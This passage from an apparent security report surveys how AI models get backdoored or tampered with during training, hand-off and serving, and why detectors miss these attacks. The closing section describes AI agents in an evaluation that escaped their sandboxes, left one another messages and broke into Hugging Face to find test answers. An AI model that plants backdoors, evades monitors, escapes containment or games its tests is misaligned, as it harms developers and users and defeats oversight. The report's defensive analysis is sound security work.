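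The accomplice hides a faint, noise-like pattern in a poisoned image. The extension recognises the pattern, removes it, feeds the image into later batches 200 times and multiplies its effect on the weights by five. The image therefore has roughly the influence of 1,000 ordinary appearances, although an auditor would find only one copy in the dataset.

Rahaman and colleagues tested this on ResNet-18, a small image classifier, with three standard image datasets. When one training image was poisoned, the trigger succeeded between 0.1% and 3.2% of the time without the extension, and between 92.0% and 97.7% of the time with it. The abstract's figure of 100% is higher than any of these single-image results. The method of marking an example suits images better than text, where a small random change produces a different word. The results show how much access to the runtime can strengthen an attack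 on a small image classifier, but they don't establish that one document could backdoor a large language model.

The team used language models to test a different attack, which steals training settings such as the learning rate. The extension hid the settings in tiny changes to the finished weights, and the accomplice recovered them without error in all 57 runs, on models of up to 7 billion weights. A firewall around the training environment would not stop this attack, because the stolen settings are hidden in the model the developer releases.

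Checks of the finished model would have trouble finding the tampering. The backdoored classifier had the same number of operations in its computation graph as a clean one, so the inspection that could expose ShadowLogic would reveal no additions. A signature on the extension would show who published it, but not what the extension does during training. Five malware scanners also raised no alarm, but Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that the scanners' public rules don't cover this kind of program, so the result is more evidence of a gap in the rules than of an unusually well-hidden program.

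They also built the attack into the widely used ONNX Runtime and got the same success rates as with their original scripts. The two versions started from the same checkpoints and used the same data and random seed, so the result shows that the attack works in real software but adds no independent evidence about how often it succeeds.

*(A)iSpy* contains one of the few arguments in this research for separation itself. In another version of the theft, the extension taught a language model to answer certain questions with code words. The code words survived five passes of clean fine-tuning and began to fade at ten. Rahaman and colleagues argue that developers still couldn't rely on fine-tuning, because a compromised runtime could put the code words back at the end. To remove them for good, a developer would have to split the work across isolated hardware.

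The argument is plausible but untested. It also supports a different boundary from the usual one, between the last stage of training and the earlier stages. The second set of machines would need its own source of software, or it might install the same extension. Moving to clean hardware would probably not remove the settings hidden in the weights, since they survived up to 200 passes of clean fine-tuning.

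### Tampered models from outside

An attacker doesn't need access to a developer's training environment if the developer downloads a model the attacker has already altered. According to Help Net Security, the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. When the researchers ran the model through Codex CLI, OpenAI's terminal coding tool, the model disclosed the project's credentials when the trigger appeared. The researchers warned companies that "almost nothing you run today would notice" such a model.

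AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a similar exercise on five models with different architectures, with one small fine-tuning run for each. It reports the same outcome in every model that was validated. The trigger was a concept the model had to infer from many small cues, so a reviewer would have no fixed phrase to search for. The author found concept triggers harder to train, because a model can learn to respond to the wrong cue. This is a security firm's account of its own demonstration, but along with ProjectDiscovery's test it suggests that the attack doesn't require a large laboratory.

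Researchers at Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe developed BadEngram, the attack that changed about 0.02% of a model's parameters. Help Net Security explains that it targets a built-in memory that some newer models use to recall what they have learned. In a separate test, the researchers confined a backdoor to the memory of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Such a backdoor might be easier to remove, since a defender who suspected it could replace the memory from a trusted copy. But it might remain if a company fine-tunes only the rest of the model.

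In all these cases the attacker tampers with the model before the company's own controls apply. Separating training from production can't prevent this, so the company depends on checking the model's origin and behaviour when it arrives. The publisher's signature doesn't help if the publisher is the attacker.

Separation can still limit what the model does next. ProjectDiscovery's model could hand over only the credentials it could reach. A login that works only on a test system would be much less useful to the attacker than one that works in both training and production.

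### What detectors catch

Researchers have had some success detecting backdoors, mostly when they could examine the model's internal activity or when the attack was crude. Banerjee and Aarne cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which probes, simple tests of that activity, detected sleeper agents. The same probes might miss a backdoor built by someone who knew about them.

Model users may soon have more convenient tools. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announces a scanner for open-weight language models and presents it as practical for checking large numbers of models. A company could run such a scanner in its quarantine zone before approving a download. Before relying on it, the company would want independent tests of how often it misses backdoors and raises false alarms.

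Detectors that examine the training data work well when enough of it is poisoned. Rahaman and colleagues tested SPECTRE and TED, which look for unusual examples, on image collections with a crude visible trigger. When 5% of the images were poisoned, the methods detected 80% to 100% of the poisoned ones. At 0.5%, they detected almost none. The main language-model experiment by Hu and colleagues used one-fifth of that poisoning rate, although results from image detectors may not carry over to text.

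Poisoned post-training data can be even harder to recognise. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, whose poisoned examples a language model judge failed to remove even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. They also describe inductive backdoors, which a model acquires by generalising from examples that contain neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. They know of no technique for detecting either attack in the data.

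A detector can also fail because it looks for the wrong kind of backdoor. Rahaman and colleagues ran BAIT, a scanner that searches a model's responses for signs of a planted answer several tokens long, on their language models with hidden training settings. BAIT classified all of them as harmless and scored one clean model as more suspicious than its backdoored counterpart. The attack used single code words or left the model's behaviour unchanged, so these results are weak evidence of how BAIT performs on the backdoors it was designed to find.

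Hu and colleagues recommend monitoring what an agent does instead of trying to prove that its model is free of tampering. Their agent eventually has to issue a command, whatever the trigger, and software outside the model can block that command or ask a person to approve it. Running the agent in an isolated space with few permissions would limit the damage if the command were carried out. This form of containment places the boundary between the agent and the machine it works on, and it can hold even when the protections on the training environment and the hand-off have both failed.

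### The missing comparison

None of these experiments ran the same attack against both a separated and an unseparated environment. Most help estimate g, the chance that tampering passes the check at the hand-off. For poisoned data, they suggest that g is high when evaluators don't know the trigger. They don't estimate s, the chance that tampering finds a side path, so they can't show how much closing side paths would help against a stolen login or a swapped checkpoint.

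Researchers could test separation directly without a large model. They could build two copies of a small training and release system, one in which training and release share accounts and storage and one in which they don't. They could give the same testers the same initial access to each copy, then measure how often a tampered model reached production and how long it took to restore a clean one. Permissions and connections would matter more than model size, so the experiment would probably cost much less than pretraining 72 models.

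## Security tests of cloud platforms and hardware

Security researchers look for side paths on commercial platforms. They typically rent the platform as ordinary customers, attack only their own test accounts, and tell the provider their findings before publishing. A successful test shows that a side path existed at the time, but not how many companies were exposed or whether a real attacker ever used it.

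### Separate projects with one powerful identity

Unit 42's *ModeLeak* (2024) examined Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for training and running models. Unit 42 is the research group of Palo Alto Networks, which sells cloud security products and recommends them in the report. This gives the company a reason to stress the danger, but Google fixed both flaws Unit 42 reported, so there is little doubt they were real.

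Vertex AI kept training and serving apart. Google's cloud divides resources into projects, each with its own permissions. A customer kept their data and model registry in their own project, while Google ran the tuning service, the customer's training code and the finished model's servers in three other projects.

However, the training code ran under a Google-supplied identity with broad rights in the customer's project. This identity could list every service account, read every table in the customer's data warehouse, create storage buckets, and read, write to or delete any bucket. Anyone with permission to create a training job could use these rights, so an employee who couldn't open a confidential dataset could submit a job that opened it.

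The other flaw was on the serving side. The researchers deployed a malicious model in their test project to imitate a company importing a poisoned model from a public hub. The model's code ran under an identity with read-only access, which was enough to copy every other model deployed in the project. The researchers also copied the adapters of fine-tuned language models, which customers couldn't export through Google's own interface.

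Both demonstrations were thefts. Unit 42 describes using the training job's identity to read and export data, but not to change a model. Tampering is also a risk, because a job that can write to every bucket can overwrite datasets, saved checkpoints and any model files stored there. The job's permissions also included one for obtaining other accounts' access tokens, which might have given it further rights. The malicious model's identity had no such power, so the test gives no reason to think that one deployed model could have altered another.

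It is less clear how far an overwritten file would have spread. Google kept copies of deployed models in its own projects, where the job's permissions on the customer's storage would not necessarily apply, so an attacker would probably have had to wait for the next training run or release. ModeLeak is therefore good evidence that side paths can exist between carefully separated projects, but weaker evidence that tampering could have reached users quickly.

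Unit 42 recommends keeping development and test environments separate from production, and letting very few people deploy models to a project that contains sensitive models. On Vertex AI, Google had separated the machines, but customers also needed to separate permissions, which they could do by creating a second project for testing. A malicious model in the test project could then have copied only test models, and a training job's excessive rights would have covered only that project's storage.

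### A model intercepted during upload

Two years later, Unit 42 found a flaw in the hand-off itself. In *Pickle in the Middle*, Hadad (2026) traced it to the Python software kit that developers use to send models to Vertex AI. The kit first copies a model to a temporary storage bucket. If the developer hadn't chosen a bucket, the kit built a name from the project's ID and region. It checked whether a bucket with that name existed, but not who owned it.

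Bucket names are unique across all of Google's cloud. An attacker who knew the project's ID, which is often public, could create the project's default bucket first. The software development kit would then upload the victim's model to the attacker's bucket, where the attacker could replace it before Google's service collected it. The attacker needed no access to the victim's project, but the attack worked only if the victim had no default bucket in that region yet and had left the bucket setting blank.

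The attacker had about 2.5 seconds to replace an uploaded model before Google's service read it. In one recorded test, an automated function detected the upload after 0.8 seconds and had replaced the file after 1.4 seconds. Google's service read the replacement about a second later. The original model was only 601 bytes, so the timing might be quite different for a language model of many gigabytes.

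Once Google's service had read the file, the attacker could no longer replace the model. This suggests that a training job with ModeLeak's write permission would also have had little time to alter a model on its way to the registry. The job would have had much longer to alter datasets and checkpoints.

The replacement file used pickle, a common Python format that can contain code. When the victim deployed the model, this code stole an access token from the server. Unit 42 found that the token also gave access to other deployments in the same Google-run project, including a complete model with its trained weights. The researchers got a model that the developer had never approved onto a production server, though they didn't use it to give users altered answers. This test is therefore more direct evidence about tampering than ModeLeak.

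Unit 42 reported the flaw on March 5, 2026, after finding it in versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0 of the kit. Google added a random string to the bucket name in version 1.144.0 on March 31 and a check of the bucket's owner in version 1.148.0 on April 15. According to The Hacker News, Unit 42 saw no exploitation by real attackers. This is only partly reassuring, because an outside company can't see most of what happens in other customers' accounts. The Hacker News also notes that the flawed code runs on the developer's side, so an old copy of the kit in a notebook or training pipeline is still vulnerable.

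Pickle in the Middle is easy to confuse with CVE-2026-2473, the public label for a separate vulnerability in Vertex AI Experiments that Google patched in February 2026. That vulnerability also involved a predictable bucket name and let outsiders run code, steal models and poison them. When The Hacker News published its article, neither Unit 42 nor Google's security bulletins listed a CVE number for Pickle in the Middle. A security team that looked up CVE-2026-2473 and saw the February patch could wrongly conclude that its model uploads were safe.

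Stricter separation of training from serving wouldn't have prevented the interception, because the model was sent by the approved route. Signing the model early and checking the signature on the serving side would have exposed the swap.

### Model names that change owners

Production systems can also fetch a tampered model directly from the public internet. This can happen through what Unit 42 calls "model namespace reuse". Hugging Face, the largest public hub for models, identifies each model by the author's name and the model's name. If an author deletes their account, anyone can register the same author name and upload a different model under the old model name. Software that fetches the model by name will then download the new one.

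Operators may notice if a model's author deletes the account, because their software gets an error until somebody else registers the name. They are less likely to notice if the author first transferred the model to a new owner, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address and the software keeps working. If the old account later disappears and an attacker registers its name, the redirect stops and the software receives the attacker's model without interruption.

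Unit 42 tested this on Vertex AI and on Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's equivalent service. Both platforms still offered models whose authors had left Hugging Face. The researchers registered abandoned names, uploaded models that contained remote-access code, and deployed them through the platforms. Both deployments gave them access to the machine serving the model. On Vertex AI this was a container with limited reach. On Azure they obtained the serving endpoint's permissions, which they describe as an initial way into the customer's environment. They removed the malicious code afterwards.

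They also searched GitHub for software that fetches Hugging Face models by name, and found thousands of repositories, some of them popular, that referred to names anyone could claim. The practice is widespread, but the count doesn't measure how many of these projects run in production or what share they make up of all projects that fetch models by name.

Google has scanned for abandoned models every day since Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, and blocks their deployment on Vertex AI. Unit 42 considers the underlying problem unsolved for anyone who fetches models by name alone. It advises developers to request an exact version, or to check a model and then copy it into storage they control. If production servers can fetch models only from the company's own registry, an attacker who takes over a public name can't reach them directly. Isolating the training environment doesn't help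 against this attack, because the model never passes through it.

### What surveys of exposed systems measure

None of these tests shows how common side paths are. The most useful survey would count how many training accounts can write to production in a random sample of AI developers. Outsiders can't do this by scanning the internet, because permissions are visible only from inside a company's account. Vendors of cloud security tools can see inside their customers' accounts, but those customers aren't a random sample, and the vendors have a commercial interest in the results. ModeLeak provides a little evidence, because the training job's broad permissions were Google's defaults and so probably applied to many customers besides Unit 42.

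Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline* reports that the security company Lava found more than 2,000 servers that exposed Nvidia's GPU monitoring tool to the internet without a login. The servers belonged to about 300 organisations, nearly half of them in the United States, and Lava estimated that the hardware was worth around $100 million. Anyone could see which processors an organisation had and how heavily it used them. Outsiders could also crash the tool through a flaw that Nvidia has since fixed.

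An open monitoring tool doesn't let an outsider change a model, though crashing it could stop operators from seeing what their processors are doing. The survey is evidence of careless configuration, but it doesn't show whether training and production share accounts or storage. The article doesn't give the number of servers Lava examined, so the 2,000 can't be turned into a rate. Lava also has a commercial interest in alarming figures.

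HD Moore, a security researcher at Dragos, tested whether companies that host AI models were leaking their customers' data. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which summarises a report by Ars Technica, reports that he sent nearly two million requests containing fake credentials and other traceable secrets. He used each secret in only one request to one provider, so any later attempt to use it showed which provider it had come from. Attackers used hundreds of the planted keys, and Moore found signs of compromise at at least three hosting providers.

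Moore's method gives strong evidence of theft when somebody uses a key, but an unused key is only weak evidence that nothing was stolen, since a thief may ignore it or save it for later. Some of the stolen requests had never reached a model, so Moore concluded that intruders were copying data where it entered the provider's systems. An intruder there might also be able to change requests, but the test wasn't designed to detect tampering.

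### Bit flips in GPU memory

Rowhammer attacks can alter a model that a server has loaded into memory. Memory chips store bits as small electric charges in closely packed rows. Reading one row many times in quick succession can drain charge from the rows beside it until a bit flips from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. An attacker can therefore change someone else's data by reading only memory they are allowed to use.

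In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) reported the first successful Rowhammer attack on the memory of a discrete graphics card. They flipped eight bits across four sections of memory on an Nvidia A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out, and used some of these flips to damage five image classifiers.

The damage depended on which bit flipped. The classifiers stored each weight as a 16-bit number, in which a few bits, called the exponent, set its scale. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a typical small weight from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655. One such change cut the accuracy of the ResNet50 classifier from 80.3% to 0.08%, which is no better than guessing among 1,000 categories. Other flips, in less important bits, made almost no difference.

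These accuracy figures are the worst results from 50 attempts, each with the flip in a different weight. Fewer attempts were usually enough. For one of the damaging flips, the classifiers had lost over 99% of their accuracy on average after eight attempts.

The attacker had to take turns with the victim running code on the same GPU, and get the victim's data placed next to the attacker's own. The victim's software also had to reuse freed memory predictably. The University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* therefore says operators of shared cloud systems are most at risk, not people with a graphics card at home.

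GPUHammer is closer to sabotage than to a backdoor, because operators would quickly notice a classifier that gets nearly everything wrong, and reloading the clean file would repair it. Planting hidden behaviour would require flipping carefully chosen bits. Lin and colleagues cite earlier research that planted backdoors with bit flips, but they didn't attempt this on a GPU.

The attack worked only with error-correcting code (ECC) turned off. ECC stores extra bits that let the hardware repair small memory errors. Turning it on slowed machine-learning programs on the A6000 by 3% to 10% and used about 6.5% of the memory. Lin and colleagues also expected two other Nvidia features to block attacks between customers, based on how the features work, but left testing them for later. Multi-Instance GPU gives each customer a separate part of the memory, and confidential computing gives one customer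 the whole processor.

### Getting past error correction

Nvidia recommended ECC against Rowhammer in July 2025, and it worked for about a year. Three attacks, called GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, could do more than damage models. By altering the GPU's page tables, which record what memory each program may use, they could gain control of the host computer, but ECC still stopped them. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* explains that the earlier attacks caused few enough bit flips for ECC to handle.

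*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to cause many more memory errors. Memory chips try to detect rows that a program reads unusually often, so earlier attacks spent much of their time reading decoy rows. GPUThor mostly reads the rows next to its target and uses decoys mainly when the chip is likely to be checking.

| Attack | Bit flips per gigabyte on an A6000 | Demonstrated result | Stopped by ECC |
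|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Useless image classifiers | Yes |
| GeForge | 18 | Control of the host | Yes |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Control of the host | Yes |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Control of the host | Yes |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | GPU crashes and control of the host | No |

The ECC on this card appears to protect memory in blocks of 16 bytes. It can repair one flipped bit in a block and detect two. Three flips can produce the same error pattern as a single flip of a fourth bit, in which case the hardware changes that correct bit and continues with four wrong bits.

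With error correction (ECC) on, Lin and colleagues caused 94 errors that the A6000 couldn't repair and one that it repaired wrongly without detecting the mistake. They could trigger an unrepairable error about once an hour, and each one stops every program on the GPU until someone resets it. They estimate that a cloud server under continuous attack would be out of service for about 5.5 hours a day.

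Both kinds of error could also give the attacker control of the host. After detecting a double flip, the GPU takes about 10 milliseconds to stop running programs, and the attacker can use the corrupted page table in that time. This method worked only with the host's IOMMU off. The IOMMU limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach, and Ubuntu systems often leave it off by default. The method using a wrongly repaired error worked even with the IOMMU on, but the researchers found only one such error. Finding usable bits took four days, and the attack then took less than two minutes.

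In this demonstration, the attacker started as an ordinary user of the machine and became its administrator. An administrator of a production server could change the model's weights, its conversation template or the software that checks its hash. Lin and colleagues didn't tamper with a language model, but the attack would have given them access to everything on the server.

The evidence covers a limited range of hardware. GPUThor worked on four Nvidia cards from the same generation but caused no bit flips on the newer GDDR6 cards in the tests, or on those with GDDR6X or high-bandwidth memory (HBM). GPUHammer had also failed on the A100, a data-centre processor with HBM. Large AI developers mostly use processors with HBM, so the successful attacks matter more for smaller services that run models on workstation cards. Lin and colleagues think others could extend their method to newer GPUs.

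Nvidia has published updated guidance on GPUThor without assigning a CVE number, according to OSG (2026), a network for shared scientific computing. Administrators can watch for sudden increases in corrected memory errors, but Lin and colleagues found that the error counter largely stops increasing after a few thousand. They recommend stronger error correction and memory chips that count how often each row is read. An operator can't add either to a card it already owns, so the practical options are to keep untrusted code off the affected cards or replace them.

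### Changing weights through a server's management hardware

In October 2026, the hardware security company Eclypsium demonstrated a more controlled way to change a model in memory, according to a CNN report carried by Scripps News. Eclypsium's researchers remotely altered a model's weights on an Nvidia computing platform, and the model then gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, a model on tampered hardware told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and the user saw no sign of it.

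The attacker generally needs to be on a network that can reach a server's data processing unit (DPU) or baseboard management controller (BMC). The DPU takes over tasks such as networking and encryption from the server's main processor, and the BMC is a small computer that lets staff manage the server remotely. An attacker with access to the DPU can read and change the server's memory directly, bypassing the operating system's permissions. Certain security settings must also be off.

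Other research suggests that attackers could take over these devices. Scripps News reports that Moore disclosed several vulnerabilities in BMCs in the summer of 2026. In the 2026 conference talk *bootkit in front of a bootkit*, Lyakhov of Eclypsium described bypassing the check meant to stop an Nvidia BlueField 3 DPU from booting unauthorised software. Lyakhov then attacked the host's memory from the DPU. Operators use DPUs partly to shield their servers, so a compromised DPU is especially useful to an attacker.

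Nvidia replied that it "did not identify anything the industry wasn't previously aware of" and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Two outside experts who reviewed the findings for CNN thought them credible. One of them, Joe FitzPatrick, said the method was fundamentally the same as other direct memory access attacks. The attack is new mostly in its target, a model whose answers the researchers changed while it apparently kept working. CNN's account gives no success rate, so it is hard to judge how reliably an attacker could produce a particular answer.

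Eclypsium, which would benefit from more spending on hardware security, doesn't dispute that protections exist but says their effectiveness depends on how operators configure and use them. The two companies therefore disagree less than it first appears. Neither company said in its statement how many operators have the right settings on, which is the important unknown.

### A backdoor split between the model and the chip

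Attackers can also build part of a backdoor into a chip. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026) describes HAMLOCK, an attack that researchers at the universities of Tennessee and Florida developed against image classifiers. The attacker changes the weights of at most three neurons so that these neurons produce unusually high values when a trigger appears in an image. A hidden circuit in the chip detects those values and forces the model to give the wrong answer.

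The altered model and the malicious chip are each nearly harmless alone. In the simplest version of the attack, the model misclassified every image with the trigger when it ran on the malicious chip. Without the chip, it misclassified fewer than 1% of them. Two scanners for tampered models, Neural Cleanse and MNTD, found nothing because the model behaved normally when they examined it.

HAMLOCK requires tampering with both the chip and the model, so it is much harder to carry out than an ordinary backdoor. It is most plausible for phones, cars and other devices whose makers order custom chips from outside suppliers.

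The attack also shows a drawback of using different hardware for training and production. If evaluators test a model on the training cluster, they won't see behaviour that appears only on the production chips. Final tests should therefore use the same type of chip, from the same supplier, as production.

### Why isolating training does not stop these attacks

The Rowhammer attacks and Eclypsium's demonstration change a model after the hand-off. The attacks would work just as well if the developer had trained the model in a sealed building, approved it correctly and delivered it on an encrypted drive, and the file's hash would still match.

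Some forms of separation do help, depending on where the attacker starts.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | When separating training helps |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | Code on the same GPU as the model | When the attacker's code is a training job |
| GPUThor | Code on an affected GPU in the server | When the attacker's code is a training job |
| Eclypsium's demonstration | A network connection to the server's DPU or BMC | When the attacker starts on a training machine |
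| HAMLOCK | A malicious chip and an altered model | When the attacker can alter the model only from training, and separation keeps the altered version out of production |

Reserving production GPUs for serving keeps training jobs away from the live model's memory, but it does not keep out other customers on a shared cloud GPU or intruders already in production.

A company might block ordinary traffic between training and production but connect every server's baseboard management controller (BMC) to one network, so that a single team can restart machines in both environments. An intruder who reached that network from a training machine could then try to change the memory of a production server. To prevent this, the company would need a separate management network for each environment, with separate staff logins.

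Separation is more useful for protecting training from a compromised production server. An attacker who uses GPUThor to gain administrator access to a server can read any credentials stored there, but those credentials help the attacker reach checkpoints or training data only if they also work in the training environment.

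## Incidents in training and production systems

Incidents show what intruders did in real systems, whereas security researchers who attack their own accounts on cloud platforms can show that an intruder could reach a model. Few incidents are well documented publicly, and many of the details come from the companies involved. The source of any claim that a model was or wasn't altered therefore matters, as do where the incident began and what stopped it.

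### Inside the training environment

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed in October 2024 that an intern had "maliciously interfered" with the training tasks of a research project. According to Futurism's translation of its statement, the interference did not affect its commercial projects or online business, and did not involve its large models. Chen reported in the South China Morning Post that the intern's team developed advertising technology. ByteDance had dismissed the intern in August and informed industry associations and the intern's university.

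Online rumours described much greater damage, with more than 8,000 processors affected and millions of dollars lost. TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024) reported that ByteDance called these claims exaggerated. The headline of an article by Rogelberg (2024), *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern*, nevertheless put the damage at $10 million. A fact check by Lv, *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*, reported that the intern had used malicious code but that the project was unaffected. It is hard to see how the project was unaffected if the intern interfered with its training, unless the team repaired the damage.

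The ByteDance case is weak evidence that separation works, even if the company's account is accurate and the sabotage began in training and never reached users. The company may have had no plans to release anything from a research project, in which case the tampering would not have reached users even without a barrier. Disrupted training is also easier to notice than a backdoor, so the case is a poor guide to how ByteDance would have fared against a more careful insider.

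Outsiders got into many more machines through Ray, an open-source framework that spreads AI computing jobs across a cluster. BeyondMachines' *Campaign dubbed ShadowRay 2.0 exploits unpatched Ray AI framework flaw* (2025) explains that Ray's designers didn't require a login because they assumed operators would run it on a closed, trusted network. Anyone who can reach an exposed cluster can therefore submit jobs to it. Attackers exploited this from September 2023 to March 2024. VentureBeat's *ShadowRay vulnerability on Ray framework exposes thousands of AI workloads* reports that the campaign affected thousands of companies and exposed passwords, keys and tokens as well as computing power. There was no patch, and security scans didn't flag the design, because its status as a vulnerability was disputed.

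The attacks resumed on a larger scale in 2025. Oligo Security's *ShadowRay 2.0* (2025) describes attackers who used Ray's own features to spread between exposed clusters and mine cryptocurrency on them. On November 5, GitLab removed the account they were using to distribute malware. By November 10 they had moved to GitHub, and the campaign was still active when Oligo published its findings. BeyondMachines adds that the attackers stole data and credentials and used the clusters to flood other systems with traffic.

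eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters* (2025) quotes Oligo's count of more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, compared with a few thousand during the first campaign. These servers were reachable, which doesn't mean that anyone had broken into them. Part of the increase may also reflect Ray's growing popularity.

An intruder who can run code on a training cluster may be able to alter checkpoints or the training program, so model tampering was possible in both campaigns. But the reported damage was theft and misuse of computing power. Someone mining cryptocurrency wants the cluster to keep running without attracting attention and has little reason to tamper with the models.

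Network isolation was a necessary control for Ray because the software had no login. Isolation would have kept these attackers out. Once they were in, containment depended on what the stolen credentials gave them access to.

### A malicious update to shared software

LiteLLM is a popular gateway that lets developers use hundreds of language models through one interface. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. The company FutureSearch was the first to report the problem to PyPI. Its *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes a release that stole credentials and spread to Kubernetes clusters, which are groups of machines that run applications together. Someone using the owner's account closed the public warning on GitHub, and hundreds of bots filled it with spam. FutureSearch concluded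 that the attackers had probably taken over the author's accounts.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the probable origin to Trivy, a tool LiteLLM used for security scanning in its build pipeline. This resembles the problem Thompson described, in which a trusted tool compromises whatever it helps to build. Build pipelines often hold the credentials needed to publish a release, so a compromised scanner can do considerable damage.

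Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM says PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026), an alert for the English health service, puts the upload at 10:39 UTC and the quarantine at 13:38, almost three hours later. If people installed the package at a steady rate, the longer period would mean about four and a half times as many installations.

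LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package for running the gateway on a server, was unaffected because its dependencies were pinned to specific versions. If a company ran this image in production while its developers installed the latest LiteLLM release on their laptops, the attackers could have stolen credentials from the laptops but not directly from the production servers. This supports the earlier advice against installing the same update in both environments on the same day.

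None of these accounts reports an altered model, and the attackers apparently preferred to steal credentials. A malicious gateway could in principle change the prompts sent to a model or the answers it returns, much like the malicious wrapper that Arif and colleagues tested. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) reports that the team checked the last 20 versions and found no signs of compromise, and that an outside company, Veria Labs, reviewed this work. Removing the bad versions stopped new installations, but affected users still had to replace any stolen credentials.

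### Grok's system prompt

Tampering with the system prompt of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, reached users. A system prompt is the standing instructions that a model receives with each conversation. According to xAI's statement, which appears in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025. The added instructions directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic.

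Grok began to discuss "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes one case in which a user had asked about a baseball player's salary. The behaviour stopped within a few hours, and many of the replies were deleted. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before explaining what had happened.

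Someone changed Grok's prompt directly in production, so isolating the training environment would not have helped. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI admitted the change had "circumvented" its review process for prompt changes. The production system therefore ran a prompt that had not passed review. If Grok's servers had accepted only prompts with a reviewer's signature, whoever made the change would also have needed a reviewer's key or control of the servers.

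The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. Whatever xAI did after the first incident didn't prevent the second. In May it promised additional checks on employees' changes and began publishing Grok's prompts. Publishing the prompts helps outsiders review official changes, but they would also need a way to confirm that the servers use the published prompt.

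Operators could easily restore the prompt because it is a short text that they can replace without retraining the model. The tampering was also easy to notice, since Grok brought up the topic with people who had asked about something else. A change that slanted answers to a few relevant questions could have lasted much longer. The extent of the effect is uncertain, since The Decoder reports that xAI had not clarified whether the same change caused Grok to question the number of people killed in the Holocaust.

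### Agents that got out of their test environments

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, the public model hub, to look for answers to their test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company had no plans to release.

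OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and mostly from each other, but it let them install software from a shared internal service that had internet access. The agents exploited flaws in this service to leave messages for one another and to reach outside systems. A service provided for installing software thus connected environments that were meant to be separate.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs. Agents in training runs had begun leaving messages in May, and an internal team noticed unauthorised internet access late that month. After heavy agent activity caused an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the service and removed exposed credentials. The rebuilt service was clean, but the agents were still connected to it and found new flaws to exploit. They had regained internet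 access by July 8.

The agents later gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect customer data or the functioning or availability of its products. Separating research from production may have helped, but OpenAI's account doesn't describe the agents trying to reach its product systems, so it isn't clear whether the separation was tested. OpenAI also quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it.

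One cause of the incident was that OpenAI had not applied several of its production safeguards to the evaluations. In a later test, OpenAI found that running the model with ChatGPT's production software and system prompt could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also believes that its existing monitoring of models' reasoning, had it been running, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. These are the company's own retrospective estimates, but they suggest that developers shouldn't monitor a test environment less closely because it is isolated.

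At Hugging Face, the intrusion began in the pipeline that processes uploaded datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a malicious dataset caused a production machine to run the agents' code. The agents then collected credentials and moved from this pipeline, which has to accept files from strangers, into several internal clusters that did not accept such files. Hugging Face fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials.

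Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or the applications it hosts. It made a stronger claim about its own published software, which it said it had "verified clean". According to a later finding summarised by Elastic (2026), a security vendor, the only customer content the agents accessed was test solutions in five datasets. OpenAI reports one case in which agents copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset without authorisation. Neither company suggests that this was an attempt to poison a model.

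The agents could probably have done more, since 14 of the credentials they found belonged to Hugging Face users and allowed changes to those users' files. An attacker who wanted to spread a backdoor might have replaced models in those accounts. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Forlini that whenever the agent issued a destructive cloud command, it only simulated the action. Hosted models may therefore have escaped tampering partly because the agents were looking for test answers, which would not protect the models from an attacker with other aims.

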